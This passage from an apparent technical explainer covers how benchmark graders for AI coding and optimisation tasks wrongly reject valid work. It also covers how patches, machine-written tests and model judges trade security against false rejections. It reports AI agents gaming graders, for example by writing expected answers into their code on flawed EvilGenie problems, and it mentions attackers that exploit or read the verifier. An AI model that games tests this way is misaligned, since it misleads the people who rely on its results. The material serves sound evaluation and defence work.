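The 0% for honest attempts on KernelBench comes from a validation step in which Zhong and colleagues, to save time, used each task's fixed reference solution instead of having a model write new solutions. The reference is ordinary PyTorch code, whereas a typical submission contains custom GPU code and compiles it with a standard PyTorch function, as the task's instructions demonstrate.

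One patch disabled some of Python's features for inspecting a running program, because exploits could use them to tamper with the grader. The function that compiles code needs the same features, but the reference solution never compiles anything, so it still passed and the loop accepted the patch. By the last round, the verifier rejected every honest kernel from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, even though the attack figures looked perfect.

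In an earlier round, a fixer happened to test a kernel that used the compiling function, noticed the fault and narrowed the patch, but later rounds copied the broader patch back from the shared collection. Another patch ran each timed trial in a new thread, which broke kernels that managed their own connection to NVIDIA's maths library. Opus's kernels often did this, and the verifier accepted only 22% of its honest kernels, compared with 94% of Gemini's. Testing the patch on known-good solutions from Gemini alone would barely have shown this problem.

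After the loop, the researchers showed a fixer one valid kernel that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. Relaxing the two defences restored acceptance to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus. All the recorded attacks still failed, so the stricter versions had added no measurable protection.

On Terminal Bench, a model acted as the solver, but honest attempts still passed less often after the grader was tightened. One solver's success shows only that the grader still accepts one valid approach. For example, in a task to repair a statistical program, the fixer added a check that compared intermediate calculations with the reference's. The check stopped programs that faked success, but it also rejected valid repairs that used a slightly different formula.

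### Three checks on every patch

Zeng and colleagues strengthened the validation step. A model first reviews the patch for changes to what the task requires. The patched verifier must then accept every stored legitimate solution, and finally a solver has to produce a new one without seeing the reference. The table shows results on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with Claude Opus 5 both as the honest solver and as an attacker that could read the verifier:

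| Validation of patches | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, no patches | 93.1% | 99.3% |
| All three checks | 91.2% | 63.1% |
| No stored solutions | 87.6% | 65.7% |
| No new solution | 91.5% | 73.2% |
| No patch review | 93.5% | 66.3% |
| No validation | 71.2% | 57.5% |

Without validation, the patches stopped slightly more attacks, but the pass rate for honest solutions was 20 percentage points lower. That version would have ranked first on attack rate alone.

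The stored solutions protected honest work more than the other two checks did. Removing the new-solution check made no clear difference to the honest pass rate, although that check did catch individual mistakes. In one task, the patched grader accepted all 11 stored solutions but no longer passed along a file that a new, equally valid solution needed. The fixer restored the file and kept the added protection.

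Repeated rounds of attack and repair also worked better than a single repair. After 15 rounds, 63.1% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 83.3% when the fixer saw up to 15 successful attacks at once and made one validated repair. Letting the hacker read the verifier mattered even more, since the final attack success rate without that access was 91.2%.

Zeng and colleagues made the easiest improvement before writing any patches. They copied the agent's output files to a separate machine and ran the verifier there. This alone cut the success rate of known exploits by Claude Opus 5 from 95.4% to 18.3%, and honest attempts passed as often as before. An optimisation grader can go further and accept only a list of trips or coordinates, because it needs nothing else from the program. Most of the exploits in the audit would then no longer work, and the hacker could concentrate on the constraint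 check.

A designer of an optimisation grader can use several existing methods as the solver instead of a language model. An exact solver, a simple greedy rule and a random search would return valid routes that differ greatly in shape and quality. The verifier should accept them all, even the poor ones, because a long route is still feasible.

### Tests that demand one particular answer

False rejections are common even in carefully checked benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software bugs, which experts selected from a larger set to remove unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

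In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced details of the implementation. One test file imported a function by a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. In one such task, the description covered one of three bugs and the tests covered all three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

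The 59.4% applies to tasks selected because a model often failed them, so it overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. It represents 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, and the other 362 may include more tasks with faulty tests. Scores near the top are still hard to interpret, because the remaining failures may be due to faults in the tests.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests were too strict, but in 9.4% of the tasks the engineers' main complaint was that incomplete repairs could pass. VentureBeat reports that an audit by Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed.

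Over-strict tests can also encourage gaming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems. In nine of them, the grader accepted only one output although several were valid, or some tests contradicted the problem statement. OpenAI's Codex wrote the expected answers into its code on four of these nine problems, Anthropic's Claude Code on three and Google's Gemini CLI on two. On the other 145 problems, no agent did so more than 2.1% of the time. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but a grader that fails valid solutions gives agents a clear reason to copy its answers, since that may be the only way to pass.

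Graders are especially likely to reject valid work on optimisation problems because many different solutions can be equally good. Even the delivery round has four ways to write its 18 km plan. A grader that compares each answer with a single stored plan would reject the other three.

### Tests written by a language model

Machine-written tests seem like an easy way to close gaps in a grader. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that 14 of 49 sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted an incorrect repair. A language model then wrote extra tests for 11 weak tasks, and a model judge decided whether they would block the faulty repairs.

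The judge approved the new tests for 10 of the 11 tasks. Rajan ran eight of the approved tests, and only one worked as intended. Six failed on the correct reference solution, in some cases because they expected the opposite of what the function was supposed to do. The judge had assessed what each test would check if it ran properly, and did not detect the broken ones.

Rajan then required every new test to pass on the reference solution before it went to the judge. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. Discarding the failed tests without replacing them would have left only 3 tasks repaired, but retries raised the number to 9. The sample is small, and the count of 9 still depends on the judge's assessment that the surviving tests would catch the faulty repairs. Running each test on the faulty repair would check this directly, just as altered solutions are used to check a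 routing verifier.

*CP-SynC* (Song and Cohen, 2026) measured the same problem for constraint checkers. Five language models wrote Python solution checkers from the descriptions of 100 problems, and these checkers wrongly rejected between 14.7% and 26.0% of the reference solutions. When the models criticised correct formulations instead, they reported nonexistent faults in 28% to 73% of cases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The experiment didn't measure how many wrong solutions the checkers accepted.

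Revising formulations to satisfy the checkers did not improve them. With Qwen3-Next, CP-SynC solved 78.0% of the problems without checkers and 77.7% with these revisions. The full system reached 82.3% by treating the checkers' results as evidence. Three checkers vote, the model that wrote the formulation may reject their criticism if it finds a fault in the checker, and three other agents see all the results before choosing a formulation.

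Majority voting among checkers prevents fewer wrong rejections than it would if their errors were independent. If three checkers each wrongly rejected 20% of valid solutions independently, the majority would wrongly reject only 10.4%. But all three can misread an ambiguous sentence in the problem description in the same way. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading model judges were worth only about two independent votes.

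Another approach is to check the grader against its sources. In *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics problems, a language model writes a verifier for each problem. A model-assisted audit then compares the code with the original problem, the reference answer and the instructions for contestants. If the instructions misstate the problem, they are sent back for correction. If only the code is wrong, the model rewrites it. The audit distinguishes these two faults, both of which make the verifier reject a valid construction. For tasks that ask for a mathematical formulation, Li and Hai avoid false alarms altogether. Their tests follow from proved properties of optimisation problems, and each flag comes with a certificate that a program can check.

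### Model judges as a second layer

A language model can also judge submissions directly and may detect a trick that no fixed test covers. Unlike machine-written tests, model judges tend to err more by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. In one study cited by Gupta and Joshi, a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong maths answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Some judges have approved answers that consisted of a single punctuation mark.

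Judges do better at recognising blatant gaming in short programs. On EvilGenie's 145 clear problems, GPT-5 missed no known case and raised one false alarm, but the whole data set had only 12 known cases. Gabor and colleagues compare this with METR's longer and more complex tasks, on which GPT-5 missed 16.7% of cases and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs.

Missing constraints are harder to spot. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) tested two model-based checks on faulty optimisation formulations. The better one found 94% of errors in the objective but only 79% of errors in the constraints, and a fifth of its reports of constraint errors were wrong.

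A judge with these weaknesses should not be able to reject a solution on its own. Suppose an ordinary verifier accepts 2% of bad solutions and rejects 1% of good ones, and a solution must also pass a judge with the error rates from the maths study. If their errors are independent, false acceptances fall to 0.7% but false rejections rise to 17%, so J drops from 0.97 to 0.82.

Flags also become unreliable when gaming is rare. If 10 of 1,000 programs game the grader, a judge with METR's rates would flag about 8 of them along with 46 honest programs. Rejecting all 54 would discard mostly honest programs, but reviewing them is much less work than reviewing all 1,000. The judge is therefore more useful for choosing which programs a person or a slower exact check should examine than for rejecting programs itself.

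### Google's precautions for AlphaEvolve

The guidance from Google Cloud for AlphaEvolve users lists several general defences, without error rates for any of them. Each closes a real gap, but most can also reject legitimate programs:

| Precaution | Gap it closes | Legitimate programs it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Ban certain Python modules and functions | Access to the grader's files or running code | Programs that use them harmlessly, for example to count processor cores |
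| Check that code outside the evolving part is unchanged | Edits to the fixed part of the program | Reformatted code, if the check compares plain text |
| Run the program twice and require identical output | Scores that depend on luck | Randomised heuristics, and searches that stop when time runs out |
| Treat runs of a few microseconds as suspicious | Stored answers | Direct formulas and programs for very small instances |
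| Fix the random seeds | Repeated tries at a noisy score | None directly |
| Keep the scoring code in a hidden file | Gaps that a model could find by reading | Programs that misread an unstated output format |
| Test the winners on held-out data | Programs fitted to the test instances | Programs meant for a single instance |

The ban covers modules for working with the operating system and inspecting code, and functions that run text as code. It helps detect suspicious programs but doesn't reliably block them, because Python offers many other ways to reach the same functions. Separating the program from the grader is more reliable and needs no list of forbidden words. The ban is at least milder than the KernelBench patch, because it examines only the program's own text, so a library that uses a banned module internally would still work.

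Requiring identical output on every run is the rule most likely to reject valid optimisation code. Many good routing programs use simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a route, so two runs might return valid plans of 18 km and 22 km, and the rule would reject the program. The grader can instead supply a seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random choices, and require the same output only when the seed is the same. Even then, a program that searches for 60 seconds may complete more steps in one run than in another, so the repeat test should limit steps instead of seconds.

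Whether luck is a problem depends on whether the user wants a solution or a program to reuse. If the aim is one packing of 26 circles, a packing found by luck is as valid as any other, and the grader only has to check it. If a company will run the program every morning on new orders, the score should be an average over several seeds. Fixed seeds make programs easier to compare, but a long search can find a program that happens to do well with those seeds. Such a program would pass the repeat test every time, so the final test needs new seeds as well as new instances.

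The speed check has a similar exception. A program that prints a stored delivery route is useless for tomorrow's orders, but when the task is to find one mathematical construction, a program that prints its coordinates has delivered the result. A very fast run is therefore a reason to test the program on another instance, if the task has one, but not to reject it.

Held-out validation rejects the fewest useful programs, as long as the new instances stay within the range given in the task description. But it can't detect a missing constraint, because the same verifier grades the new instances.

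A designer can run each precaution on the known-good collection to measure how much valid work it rejects. The collection should include a randomised heuristic, a search that stops at a time limit, a program that runs on several processor cores and one that uses a direct formula. A precaution that rejects any of these can still trigger a review, but it shouldn't set the score to zero by itself.
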